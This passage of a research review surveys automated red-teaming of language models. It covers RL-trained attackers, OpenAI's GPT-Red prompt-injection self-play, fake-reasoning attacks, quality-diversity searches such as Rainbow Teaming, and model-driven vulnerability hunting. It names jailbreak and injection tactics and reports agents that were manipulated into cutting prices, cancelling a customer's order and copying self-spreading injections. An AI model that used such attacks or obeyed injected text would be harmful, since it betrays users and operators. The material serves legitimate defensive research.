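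After 12 rounds, the scores were 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. The attackers' first attempts now succeeded on 58–85% of the goals, up from at most 4%. With eight attempts, every attacker succeeded on all 26 goals, up from 15–23% of them before training.

In two of the runs, variety rose to 1.41 and 1.66 within two updates before it fell, so a short experiment could have suggested that training widens the search. Part of the later fall is due to longer attacks, because longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the final scores were between 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also looked at interim results before deciding when to stop, which may make the fall look more certain than it is.

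The first and third runs had the same variety score but different mixes of techniques. Tava used software to sort the successful attacks into seven broad families. By the end of the first run, 79% of successes framed the request as fiction or a hypothetical. In the third run, only 32% did, and three other families each accounted for between 17% and 30%.

The trained attacker's reach also looks better when measured by counts of successful attacks than by the variety score. Across the three runs, hypothetical framing rose from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three, while attempts to override the target's instructions fell from 17% to 8%. But total successes rose from 541 to 5,616 for the same number of attempts, so successful overrides increased from about 90 to about 430. Only the two rarest families of attack, disguised requests and claims of authority, showed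 no clear gain.

By this rough count, the trained attacker resembles the faster attacker in the theory table more than the narrow one, which got worse at everything except the attack it used most. The defender was also learning during this time. But each family is much broader than a failure class, so the attacker may have stopped finding some classes within a family that was growing.

### Does training the defender help?

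In the second study, Tava compared three versions of the training. The first kept the defender fixed. The second trained it alongside the attacker, as before. The third did the same but halved the attacker's learning rate, which limits how much each update changes the attacker.

| Version | Variety after 12 attacker updates | After 24 | Share of attempts that succeeded after 12 | After 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
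| Fixed defender | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Defender trained too | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Defender trained too, slower attacker | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

After 12 updates, training the defender seems to have prevented most of the narrowing, but after 24 it had made almost no difference. Tava concludes that it delayed the narrowing by about six updates. The slower attacker kept more of its variety partly because it had learned less. When Tava compared the versions at similar success rates, the slower attacker's attacks were less varied than those of the attacker with the normal learning rate and a trained defender.

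Each version ran only once, and chance matters a good deal early on. The first two versions had the same design until after the second attacker update, but their scores differed by 0.16 at that point. In the three runs from the first study, variety was between 0.70 and 0.76 after 12 updates, so 0.891 is unusually high. Using the average of all four runs would reduce the gap with the fixed defender from 0.40 to about 0.27.

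By the end of the second version, more than 80% of attacks in each round began with the same four words. Those attacks succeeded about 62% of the time, and the others about 52%. If attacks with the common opening made up 85% of a group, the GRPO formula would give them an average advantage of +0.03 and the others −0.17. Tava recorded values near zero for the common opening and between −0.12 and −0.18 for the others. The training was therefore making the other attacks less likely even though they worked about half the time.

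Both of Tava's studies and AdvGRPO penalised the attacker during training for drifting from the original model, the remedy that Avestimehr and colleagues analysed, but the attackers' range of attacks still narrowed. The judge may also have contributed. Tava used the same judge throughout, and so cannot tell whether the favoured attacks exploited the defender or were a kind that this judge tends to score highly.

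### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger attacker, which it trained mainly to find prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, explain that the attacker and its defenders learn together through *self-play*. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a task for a defender and a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text, such as a web page, an email or a file.
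2. GPT-Red receives a goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data. It can test drafts on the defender a limited number of times and revise them after seeing the results.
3. GPT-Red submits one final attack, and automatic checks reject it if it changes anything that a real outsider could not.
4. GPT-Red earns a reward if a valid attack achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing its original task.
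5. Both models update.

As a defender learns to resist a trick, the trick earns less reward, so the attacker has to find another. In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues saw the attacker's success rate dip when the defender caught up and recover when the attacker changed its approach. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, which suggests that the attacker kept old skills while learning new ones, rather than cycling through the same few tricks.

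GPT-Red started as GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time, and trained against GPT-5.5 and a range of earlier models. The tasks covered web browsing, email, calendars, coding and images, and included some chat jailbreaks. OpenAI used about as much computing power to train it as it had for reinforcement learning on its recent GPT-5 models. By comparison, Tava's first study used one GPU per run, and Bullwinkel and colleagues used four.

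### Evidence that GPT-Red has longer reach

The most direct evidence comes from comparing GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, the model it started from. Wallace and colleagues gave both attackers the same tools and ten data-theft tasks against a coding agent, none of which GPT-Red had trained on. Each attacker could choose which task to try next and use what it learned from one task on another. The researchers ran each attacker three times and plotted successful injections against tokens used.

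GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 progressed at a similar pace on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red continued to solve harder ones. An attacker that was just faster at everything would have led on the easy tasks too. The pattern looks more like the wider attacker in the theory table, which matched the baseline on four classes and beat it only on the fifth.

But GPT-5.5 might have solved the harder tasks with many more tokens. The test also counted tasks rather than failure classes, and a difficult task may need a more careful version of a known trick rather than a different trick.

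The order in which attacks appeared also suggests that training widened the range of attacks the attacker could find. Early in training, the attacker mostly told the defender to ignore its instructions. Later, it began to write "fake chain-of-thought" attacks, in which the planted text imitates the defender's own reasoning, so the defender may treat the text's conclusions as its own. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), calls this a novel class of attack and reports success rates above 95% against GPT-5.1.

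Late discovery alone is weak evidence that training widened the range of failures the attacker could find, but these late attacks were also stronger and more complex. Training had clearly made them much more likely, since they became common enough for one training run to specialise in them.

Wallace and colleagues also trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine fixed defenders. They then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always work, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

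Chance could explain some of these failures. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran successful human attacks on the models those attacks had broken, and many failed the second time. An attack's wording can also affect whether it transfers, even if the underlying flaw is the same.

Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that GPT-Red found prompt injections that could spread between agents. Simulated agents copied the injections into their own emails and files, where other agents could encounter them. OpenAI disclosed this in September 2026 and saw no effects outside the simulation. This outcome is more serious than a single theft of data, but the idea was not new. Dziemian and colleagues cite work from 2024 on prompt injections that spread in the same way.

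### How new was the fake reasoning attack?

Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red found the fake reasoning attack independently, at about the same time as other researchers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) started from a theory instead of an automated search. They suspected that language models judge who wrote a text mainly by its style, even when labels identify the source, and they designed a fake reasoning attack to test this.

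When Ye and colleagues tested models on a data-theft task, ordinary injections worked no more than 2% of the time against all but one of them. Adding fake reasoning raised the success rate to between 56% and 70%. The quality of the argument hardly mattered in a separate test, where absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when the researchers kept the argument and stopped imitating the style of the target's reasoning, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

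They also found that ordinary injections depend on the same confusion about who wrote the text. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% when the model's internal activity showed the least confusion to 70% when it showed the most. Fake reasoning may therefore be a new way to exploit the confusion that ordinary injections already rely on, and a model that reliably kept track of where text came from would resist both.

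People had also used fake reasoning in a public red-teaming contest in late 2025. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the contest's attacks into 27 strategies, and this one had the highest success rate. OpenAI wrote in July 2026 that it had been training GPT-Red's precursors for six months, so people may well have used it first.

In the contest, however, fake reasoning succeeded only 4.3% of the time, barely more than the next strategy at 4.1%. OpenAI's 95% comes from a different test with a single target, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that training mainly made the attacker better at using the technique. If so, even with its best-known discovery, GPT-Red did more to speed up the search for known kinds of failures than to find new ones.

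### GPT-Red against human attackers

OpenAI also compared GPT-Red with people, using an internal copy of the contest's scenarios. GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of them, versus 13% for people. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training, so the result shows its skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

It is less clear what the 13% measures. In the contest, people collectively broke at least 35% of the scenarios attempted on each model, including GPT-5.1. Unless OpenAI's copy was much harder, 13% cannot be the share of scenarios that people could break collectively. Wallace and colleagues compare average attack success rates, so the figure probably reflects how often individual human attacks worked. It would then measure speed, and the share of scenarios that people could break together would be considerably higher.

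Being able to test drafts also explains part of GPT-Red's lead. GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. People in the contest could also see replies and try again before submitting an attack. However, they varied in skill, chose their own targets, and mostly faced models with reasoning switched off.

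Wallace and colleagues warn that GPT-Red is not better than people in every way, because people may find "novel scenarios or classes of attack not considered by GPT-Red". This could be true even if GPT-Red has a higher average success rate. Checking it would require comparing the classes of failure that people and GPT-Red found, to see which ones each missed.

GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red got the agent to cut a price to $0.50, order an expensive item and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. It did this by posing as a trusted administrator, an old technique that it adapted to an unfamiliar system.

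### What happened when OpenAI trained on its attacks

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6, which became much harder to break. One version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), attacks through tools and outside content succeeded more often. In the contest scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. The success rate of fake reasoning attacks fell from about 95% on GPT-5.1 to about 4% on GPT-5.6.

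GPT-5.6 did less well on some harder tests. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks, then tested it on the stronger half and on types of task left out of training. It resisted more than half of the attacks in each test, and 89% in the best case. Training on weaker attacks therefore gave some protection against stronger ones, but many still succeeded.

This training is also a rough version of the repair test for failure classes. GPT-5.6 resisted every human attack in the contest's dataset, apart from one that the judge had wrongly marked as a success. If training on GPT-Red's attacks caused this resistance, many of the human attacks shared causes with failures that GPT-Red had already found. But GPT-5.6 differed from earlier models in other ways too, and resisting old attacks is easier than resisting people who can adapt to the new model. The low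 failure rates against GPT-Red are also weak evidence about attacks that GPT-Red never tries, because GPT-Red helped to train the defender.

### Why the small and large studies differ

Tava's attackers and AdvGRPO came to use a narrower range of attacks, while Wallace and colleagues describe GPT-Red's attacks as strongly diverse. But OpenAI's attackers also often collapsed onto a narrow group of strategies in preliminary experiments with only one defender. Training the attacker without updating the defender also made collapse more likely.

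The number of defenders is therefore the best-supported explanation. To see why it might matter, suppose trick A works 60% of the time on the first defender and never on the second, while trick B works 50% of the time on both. An attacker that trains only against the first defender will settle on A. If it trains against both equally but cannot tell them apart, it will settle on B, because B works 50% of the time on average and A only 30%.

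If the attacker can test the defender before attacking, it does best by using A on the first defender and B on the second, for an average of 55%. Having several defenders may therefore not preserve variety unless the attacker can find out which one it faces. GPT-Red could test its drafts, but Tava's attacker had to write each attack without seeing how the defender responded.

The defenders' ability to learn may also matter. Each of Tava's defender updates was small, and the attacker's success rate stayed high or kept rising. Such a defender puts little pressure on the attacker to abandon the attack it uses most. Tava notes that training the defender more extensively could give a different result.

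The effects of scale and the range of tasks are harder to judge, because GPT-Red differed from the smaller attackers in both. A more capable starting model probably knows more techniques. A trick that works in an email may fail in an image or a code file, so varied tasks could reward variety much as varied defenders do. More computing power alone could reduce variety. More training did so in Tava's experiments, and nothing in the GRPO formula would reverse this effect at a larger scale.

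The studies also measured variety differently. Tava calculated embedding distances, while Wallace and colleagues judged GPT-Red's variety by reading its attacks. Both methods are useful, because when Bullwinkel and colleagues used an entropy bonus, the distance rose, but the researchers found by reading the attacks that they repeated the same idea in different settings. Neither method counts failure classes, and GPT-Red's attacks might have become less varied on Tava's measure while still looking diverse to a reader.

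OpenAI's choice of test data suggests that its attackers still narrowed somewhat, each towards one kind of attack. To test GPT-5.6 on direct injections, Wallace and colleagues collected attacks from several training runs. One run had specialised in fake reasoning, another in false system instructions, and a third in short messages with unusual formatting. Some of the variety came from combining these runs, much as an ensemble of fuzzers covers more than its best member.

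## Search methods that reward variety

Attackers trained only to succeed tend to repeat themselves, as Tava measured. Researchers in evolutionary computing worked on a similar problem long before language models. Their programs breed many candidate solutions and keep some for being different, even if they are not the best.

### Searching without a goal

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) argued that rewarding progress toward a goal can prevent a search from reaching it. Suppose a program evolves robots to escape from a maze and scores each one by its straight-line distance from the exit. If only a wall separates a dead end from the exit, robots that drive into the dead end score better than robots on the real route, which have to move away from the exit first. The program therefore keeps breeding from the robots in the dead end.

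*Novelty search* replaces that score with a measure of how far a robot *x* ended up from the *k* most similar earlier robots, *μ*<sub>1</sub> to *μ*<sub>k</sub>:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

A robot whose three nearest predecessors stopped 1, 2 and 3 centimetres away scores 2, and one whose three nearest stopped 20, 25 and 30 centimetres away scores 25. Once many robots have stopped in the dead end, stopping there scores almost nothing, so the search spreads into other corridors and may find the exit. Lehman and Stanley found that novelty search did significantly better than goal-directed search at navigating mazes and at getting a two-legged robot to walk. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* adds that measures of progress become less informative as the goal becomes more ambitious.

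A red-teamer has a similar problem when a target refuses everything, because no failed attack looks closer to success than any other. But a maze has a limited number of places to stop, while an attacker rewarded only for novelty could keep writing new harmless nonsense forever. Most red-teamers who borrow from this work therefore use *quality-diversity* methods, which look for attacks that work and differ from one another.

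### Keeping the best attack in each category

The most common of these methods is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. For red-teaming, it works like this:

1. The researcher draws up a grid of categories, such as kinds of harm by styles of attack, and puts a few starting attacks in it.
2. The program picks an attack from the grid at random and changes it.
3. It tries the new attack on the target, and a judge scores the reply.
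4. It puts the new attack in the cell that matches its categories. If another attack is already there, the program keeps only the better one.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat thousands of times. The grid below shows two rounds of an invented example, with scores from 0 (harmless reply) to 1 (fully harmful).

| | Role-play | Claimed authority | Fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.6 | empty | empty |
| Private data | empty | empty | 0.5 |
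| Fraud | empty → 0.2 | 0.3 → 0.7 | empty |

In the first round, the program picks the role-play attack that draws insults and rewrites it to ask for help with fraud. The result scores 0.2, but the program keeps it because its cell was empty. In the second round, the program picks this attack and changes the role-play to a claim of authority. The new version scores 0.7 and replaces the 0.3 attack.

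The best attack in the grid therefore descends from the worst. A program that kept only its highest-scoring attack would have discarded the 0.2 attack after the first round. Researchers call weak attacks that lead to stronger ones *stepping stones*.

### Rainbow Teaming

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to use quality-diversity search to attack language models. Its grid crossed ten kinds of harm with ten styles of attack, and Llama 2 70B both rewrote the attacks and judged which of two replies was worse. After 2,000 rounds, about 92% of the 100 cells held an attack that worked against Llama 2 7B or Llama 3 8B, and 98% held one that worked against two less protected models.

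Two simpler searches had lower success rates than Rainbow Teaming. One wrote every attack from scratch, and the other only rewrote attacks within their own cell. Samvelyan and colleagues also searched for trivia questions that a model would get wrong. Rainbow Teaming, which builds on earlier questions, filled 97% of the categories in that grid, with an average score of 0.91. Writing every question from scratch still filled 90%, with an average score of 0.79.

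A full grid doesn't guarantee 100 different attacks. Rainbow Teaming rejects a rewritten attack if its wording is too close to the original. When the researchers removed this filter, the success rate rose to 99%, but a measure of shared wording rose from 0.42 to 0.79, because the search reused effective prompts in many cells. The program also assigns each attack to the cell it was written for, without checking that it belongs there.

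Samvelyan and colleagues then ran something close to the repair test for failure classes. They trained Llama 2 7B to refuse 1,200 of the attacks they had found, which cut the success rate of 300 others from 92% to 0.3%. By that measure, nearly all the attacks shared causes that one round of training could remove. But when they ran Rainbow Teaming again on the repaired model, it still succeeded in 39% of cells. The attacker was no stronger than before, so at least some failures outside the repaired group had already been within its reach. Testing the repair only on the 300 old attacks would have missed them.

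### Larger archives and smaller search spaces

Keeping only one attack per cell discards an unfamiliar trick if it scores slightly lower than a familiar one. In *RainbowPlus*, Dang, Ngo and Hy (2025) let each cell hold every attack that scores above a threshold. They compared this method with Rainbow Teaming on four targets, using a small attacker, Qwen2.5-3B, and six sets of starting prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, 70–76% of the attacks stored by RainbowPlus worked, compared with 36–47% for Rainbow Teaming. On Gemma 2 9B, the figures were 40–87% and 3–14%.

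RainbowPlus produced between 6,000 and 10,500 attacks per target, compared with 100 for Rainbow Teaming. This gap is little evidence that RainbowPlus finds a wider range of failures, because Rainbow Teaming keeps only one attack in each of its 100 grid cells. Measured variety in wording was about the same for both methods on three of the four targets and slightly lower for RainbowPlus on Gemma. RainbowPlus generates up to 20 new versions of an attack per round, so extra attempts may explain some of its higher success.

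Dang and colleagues also compared RainbowPlus with nine other methods on HarmBench. It succeeded on 81.1% of requests on average across 12 target models, compared with 77.2% for the runner-up, AutoDAN-Turbo, and ran about nine times faster. Almost all of its lead comes from one old model, Llama 2 7B, where it scored 79% and AutoDAN-Turbo scored 36%. Without that model, the gap shrinks to about 0.3 percentage points. On GPT-4.1 Nano, AutoDAN-Turbo scored 20.5% and RainbowPlus scored 6%.

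In *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety*, Mitra (2026) evolved attack strategies instead of wording. Each attack combines one of six strategies, such as role-play or a hypothetical framing, with one of six ways to encode the text, and a program turns the combination into a prompt. Strategy, encoding and six ranges of prompt length form a grid of 216 cells. The search filled 36 of them, and coverage stopped rising after about 20 of the 30 generations.

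Mitra takes the plateau to mean that the search had explored its space, but that space had only 36 combinations of strategy and encoding. Random selection would need about 150 attempts on average to try them all, and Mitra's search had up to 900 per target. Mitra didn't run a random baseline, so the coverage figure can't show that evolution helped. A combination also counts as covered even if the target refused the attack.

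The results differed between targets. GPT-4o-mini failed against hypothetical framing with encoded text but refused direct requests, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed against some direct requests with encoded text. The judge scored Claude 3.5 Sonnet's replies as ambiguous, 0.4 out of 1, for every strategy, so the search had no higher-scoring attacks to build on. But the judge looked only for typical refusal phrases, and it misclassified about 12% of the replies that Mitra checked by hand.

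### Adding novelty to the training reward

Reinforcement learning can reward variety without a grid. One early method was *curiosity-driven red-teaming*, by Hong and colleagues (2024), which penalises an attacker for writing attacks similar to its earlier ones. Beutel and colleagues had their attacker write a series of attacks on the same goal and scored each new attack *p*<sub>T</sub> by its similarity to the closest earlier one:

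$$R_{\mathrm{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\,\mathrm{sim}(p_t,p_T)$$

They multiplied this by the success score and a length factor. An attack that fully succeeds but closely copies an earlier one, with a variety score of 0.05, receives a reward of at most 0.05. A less similar attack with a success score of 0.6 and a variety score of 0.5 can receive up to 0.3, whereas a reward for success alone would have favoured the copy.

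The table shows how the methods did in jailbreak tests against GPT-4 Turbo. "Style variety" leaves out differences that come only from the goal.

| Method | Attempts that succeeded | Variety | Style variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Beutel and colleagues' full method | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

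The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower, but its style variety was about ten times as high. The curiosity result is unreliable because the success rate varied greatly across three training runs. Success means a general classifier flagged the reply as harmful. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the reply met the specific goal assigned to the attacker, the full method succeeded only 3% of the time. The attacker had learned to vary its style, but its prompts mostly did not pursue the assigned goals.

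In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues tested whether an attacker can learn skills that carry over to new goals. They trained Qwen3-8B at NVIDIA on one set of goals and tested it on others, such as getting a model to output hidden control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal. Without a reward for variety, training raised the attacker's success rate from 34% to 85% on the goals it had trained on, but only from 21% to 29% on the new ones.

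The team then added a reward for differing from attacks that the untrained model had written. In one configuration, the attacker succeeded slightly less often on familiar goals and more often on unfamiliar ones, and its successful attacks were more varied than even the untrained model's. This suggests that a narrow attacker has partly overfitted to its training goals. But in the configuration that had worked best without the extra reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded.

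Each result comes from a single run, so chance may explain some of the difference. The reward also compared new attacks only with the untrained model's attacks and not with one another, so an attacker could satisfy it by settling on one trick that the untrained model never used. Padmakumar and colleagues read samples from the trained attackers and could not identify anything new in the attacks from those trained with the variety reward.

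### Does a strong attacker need to be told to vary?

The experiments so far mostly change the objective and keep the attacker the same, while Panfilov and colleagues did the reverse. To separate the effect of the objective from that of attacker strength, researchers would need to test a weak and a strong attacker on each objective, with the same number of attempts, and count the failure classes found. None of the studies discussed here does this, but some come close.

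Samvelyan and colleagues compared Rainbow Teaming with PAIR, which tries to win on one goal at a time, on 100 harmful behaviours.

| Search method | Attacker | Behaviours broken, benchmark's judge | Behaviours broken, Llama Guard as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Mixtral | 4 | not reported |
| PAIR | Llama 2 70B | 1 | 11 |
| Rainbow Teaming | Llama 2 70B | 7 | 41 |

Mixtral seems to be the better attacker when both models use PAIR, but Llama 2 broke more behaviours than Mixtral when Llama 2 searched for variety. The difference between seven and four could easily be chance. The gap between 41 and 11 is too large to be chance, but it compares only the two methods with the same attacker. Rainbow Teaming also gave Llama 2 human-written examples for each attack style, so Llama 2 had help with technique as well as a different objective.

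A search for variety still needs an attacker that can write effective attacks. Rainbow Teaming had a success rate of over 90% with a 70-billion-parameter attacker. When Dang and colleagues used a 3-billion-parameter attacker, the method's success rate was below 65% on every target, though the targets, judges and number of rounds also differed. The untrained model that Beutel and colleagues used wrote varied attacks, but they almost never worked.

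Learning which attacks work can even increase the variety of successful ones. Help Net Security's *Automated LLM red teaming gets a learning layer* describes a Capital One system that pairs harmful requests with known jailbreak tactics, from a pool of more than 8 trillion combinations. Choosing combinations at random gives variety, but most attempts fail. The system learns which combinations are promising, and has a setting that favours either breadth or repeated success. Over 10,000 attempts, it more than doubled the success rate of random choice and succeeded with a wider range of harmful requests. But its successes fell into categories the pool's creators had already documented, so it mainly found known kinds of failure faster.

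Bhatt, Wood and colleagues (2026), in *Large Empirical Case Study*, came closest to comparing a stronger attacker with a more varied search. They looked for prompt injections in an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, using Go-Explore, an algorithm that records the new situations it reaches and returns to them to explore further. One search agent with several enhancements found five verified attacks, all of one type. A group of three simpler search agents, each running for a minute, found two attacks of two types. A single simple search agent running for three minutes found none.

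Bhatt and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between quantity and variety. But one agent in the group found both of the group's attacks while the other two found nothing, so the result is weak evidence about the value of combining agents. All of these runs also used the same *random seed*, the number that determines a program's random choices. When the team tried five seeds elsewhere in the study, the number of alerts per run ranged from 0 to 16, and the seed had a bigger effect than the setting they were testing. Most alerts in the study were also false alarms.

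Their larger and more informative experiment ran up to 100 simple attacking agents, each with its own seed. The number of attack types levelled off at four after about 20 agents, while the number of attacks kept growing, to 54. Böhme and Falk found a similar pattern when they added machines. When the team put a filter in front of the target agent, only one type got through, however many attackers they ran. The types describe the action the target agent took, such as writing a file, so a new cause of a familiar action would not have counted as a new type.

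### Failures that no category describes

The main weakness of a grid is that someone has to choose its categories before the search begins. It can show a developer that a known technique works for an unexpected kind of harm, but like a fixed list of strategies, it has no place for a technique that nobody has thought of. Dang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future systems could work out the categories automatically.

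A search can still save an attack of an unknown kind in a cell with the wrong label. RainbowPlus is more likely than Rainbow Teaming to keep such an attack, because the attack doesn't have to score higher than every other one in its cell, but someone would have to find it among thousands of others.

One alternative is to let the list of techniques grow. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that searches for recent jailbreak research, proposes new attack types and writes the code for them. The system keeps attack types that succeed in at least 30% of trial runs. It started with four human-designed attacks and added eight, some copied from published work and others its own, such as attacks based on logic puzzles.

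AutoRedTeamer succeeded on 82% of requests against Llama 3.1 70B with all 12 attacks, 78% with only the eight it had added, and 75% with only the original four. The added attacks were therefore about as effective as the human-designed ones. But adding them to the original four raised the success rate by only seven percentage points, so most of the requests they succeeded on were probably ones that the human-designed attacks could also break. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the full system succeeded 28% of the time, while four other automated methods succeeded 5% of the time or less.

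That is a larger gain, and it came on a target that had resisted most other methods. Zhou and colleagues don't report how much of it came from attacks that the system invented. One of the original four attacks, a jailbreak written by a human expert, succeeded 14% of the time by itself. Much of the list of attacks that the system built up also came from papers people had written, so AutoRedTeamer can give an attacker techniques that are new to the attacker but already known to researchers.

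Other systems sort attacks into *species* by similarity instead of using a list of categories. They choose which attacks to combine partly by species, so that one successful species doesn't take over. *Diversifying Toxicity Search in Large Language Models Through Speciation* (2026) introduced one of these systems, ToxSearch-S. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the most toxic results from ToxSearch-S were competitive with those from RainbowPlus. RainbowPlus's attacks were more spread out by embedding distance, while those of ToxSearch-S formed tighter groups.

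In *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, Shelar and Desell (2026) tested four ways of grouping attacks into species, running each ten times with 2,000 attempts per run. They measured similarity either by embeddings or by whether a language model predicted that two prompts implied each other. An attack could join a species either if it was close to the species' best attack or if a chain of similar attacks connected it to the other members.

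On a scale from 0 to 1, the 50 best attacks scored an average of 0.80 with both methods that used chains, 0.69 and 0.63 with the two that used a best attack, and 0.60 with a search without species. These figures are medians. Results varied so much between runs that chance could explain the advantage of chains. The best attacks became less varied over time in every version.

The number of species did not reliably indicate what the search had found. One of the two top-scoring versions typically ended with only two species, one of which contained nearly everything. In an earlier trial of that version's sorting method, 81% of the grouped attacks were in a species mostly about another topic, because chains of slightly similar prompts had linked unrelated requests.

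In the other top-scoring version, the highest-scoring species covered 20 topics. The strongest attacks of the two-species version covered seven, and many were paraphrases of a single starting prompt. But Shelar and Desell labelled the topics by matching attacks to the 50 prompts that began every run, so their count measures how much of the original range survived and would miss any topic absent from those prompts. Both versions also group attacks into species by their text, not by why the target failed, so two species may exploit the same flaw.

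## Language models looking for flaws in real software

Causes of failures are easier to count in ordinary software. Fuzzers and people have searched some programs for decades, so if a language model finds an old flaw in one of them, the earlier searchers either missed it or never looked there. This is a useful but loose natural comparison, because the searchers didn't have equal budgets or instructions to look in the same places.

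### How Anthropic searched with Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that proved unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers, so that they could repair their software before similar models became widely available. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, describe how they used it to look for *zero-days*, or flaws that nobody had reported before:

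1. The model ranked every file in a project from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting flaw.
2. Many copies of the model each took a different file, starting with the highest-ranked, and received a short prompt asking for a vulnerability.
3. Each copy read the code, guessed what might be wrong, ran the program to test the guess, and wrote a report if it found something.
4. Another copy read the reports and discarded flaws that were real but unimportant.

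Giving each copy a different file was partly a way to get variety, since it made the team less likely to find the same flaw hundreds of times.

A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a library that many video services use, cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws and a less serious one that was 16 years old.

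*Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* (Cimpanu, 2026) reports that by late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 23,000 vulnerabilities in over 1,000 open-source projects and were still analysing them. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their account in April, developers had fixed fewer than 1% of the flaws found by then, so the team could describe only a few. It chose some particularly interesting ones, which may be quite unlike a typical finding.

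### Running code and reading it

Fuzzers had run the faulty line in FFmpeg millions of times without catching the problem, according to Anthropic. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices. A table records which slice each part of the picture belongs to, with one number reserved to mean "no slice". Real videos have only a handful of slices per frame, so their numbers never get close to the reserved one. But in a frame with tens of thousands of slices, one slice would receive that number. FFmpeg would then treat an empty space as part of that slice and write to memory it shouldn't touch.

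A fuzzer can run this line any number of times without a crash, because the line works correctly with ordinary numbers. Coverage guidance doesn't help much, because a frame with 50 slices runs much the same code as one with five, so the fuzzer is unlikely to keep it and build towards 50,000. Someone reading the code can notice that the slice count has no upper limit while the table does, and work out what would happen if the count grew too large.

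The OpenBSD flaw takes more reasoning to find, because a searcher has to combine several facts that are each usually harmless. The flaw is in the code that tracks which parts of a transmission have arrived, and it causes a crash only if one number is both below a certain value and above a higher one. That is impossible in ordinary arithmetic, but computers store these numbers in a fixed amount of space, so a large enough difference between two of them wraps around, like a car's mileage counter, and both comparisons can come out true. An earlier check should have rejected such numbers, but it tested only one end of a range.

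A fuzzer's chance of finding either flaw may be above zero in the discovery formula, but years of fuzzing found neither, so in practice language models can find flaws that fuzzers can't. The comparison with people is less clear, because people can also reason about code and may have missed these flaws because they never examined the right lines closely enough.

A 17-year-old flaw that Mythos found in FreeBSD, another operating system, supports this explanation. The code copied data from the network without properly checking that it would fit, which is one of the oldest mistakes in programming. Carlini and colleagues call the flaw relatively straightforward, although it let an outsider take full control of some servers. They suggest a model can search even the files people skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before".

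Fuzzers also rely on crashes to find flaws, and some flaws don't cause any. If a login page lets in the wrong person, the program keeps running normally. Mythos found several such flaws, including ways to log in without a password. A fuzzer would miss them unless someone wrote a special check, just as a red-teamer's judge misses any failure it can't detect. But without a crash to confirm these flaws, Carlini and colleagues didn't have their most reliable protection against false alarms.

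### 271 repairs in Firefox

Mozilla ran an early version of Mythos Preview on the code of its Firefox browser. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities the model found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, meaning that ordinary browsing could trigger them, according to *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). If each vulnerability needed its own repair, Mythos Preview found up to 271 new classes of failure.

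Mozilla also considered whether any of these flaws were of a new kind in a much broader sense. It had seen no category of flaw that people can find and Mythos can't, and no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. If both observations are right, Mythos can find about the same kinds of flaws as the best human researchers, but much faster.

These are experienced engineers' impressions, and nobody has tested them directly. A flaw often looks easy to find once somebody has explained it. In April, Mozilla fixed 41 bugs that outsiders had reported. It could test the first claim by checking how many of them Mythos can find in the code from before the fixes.

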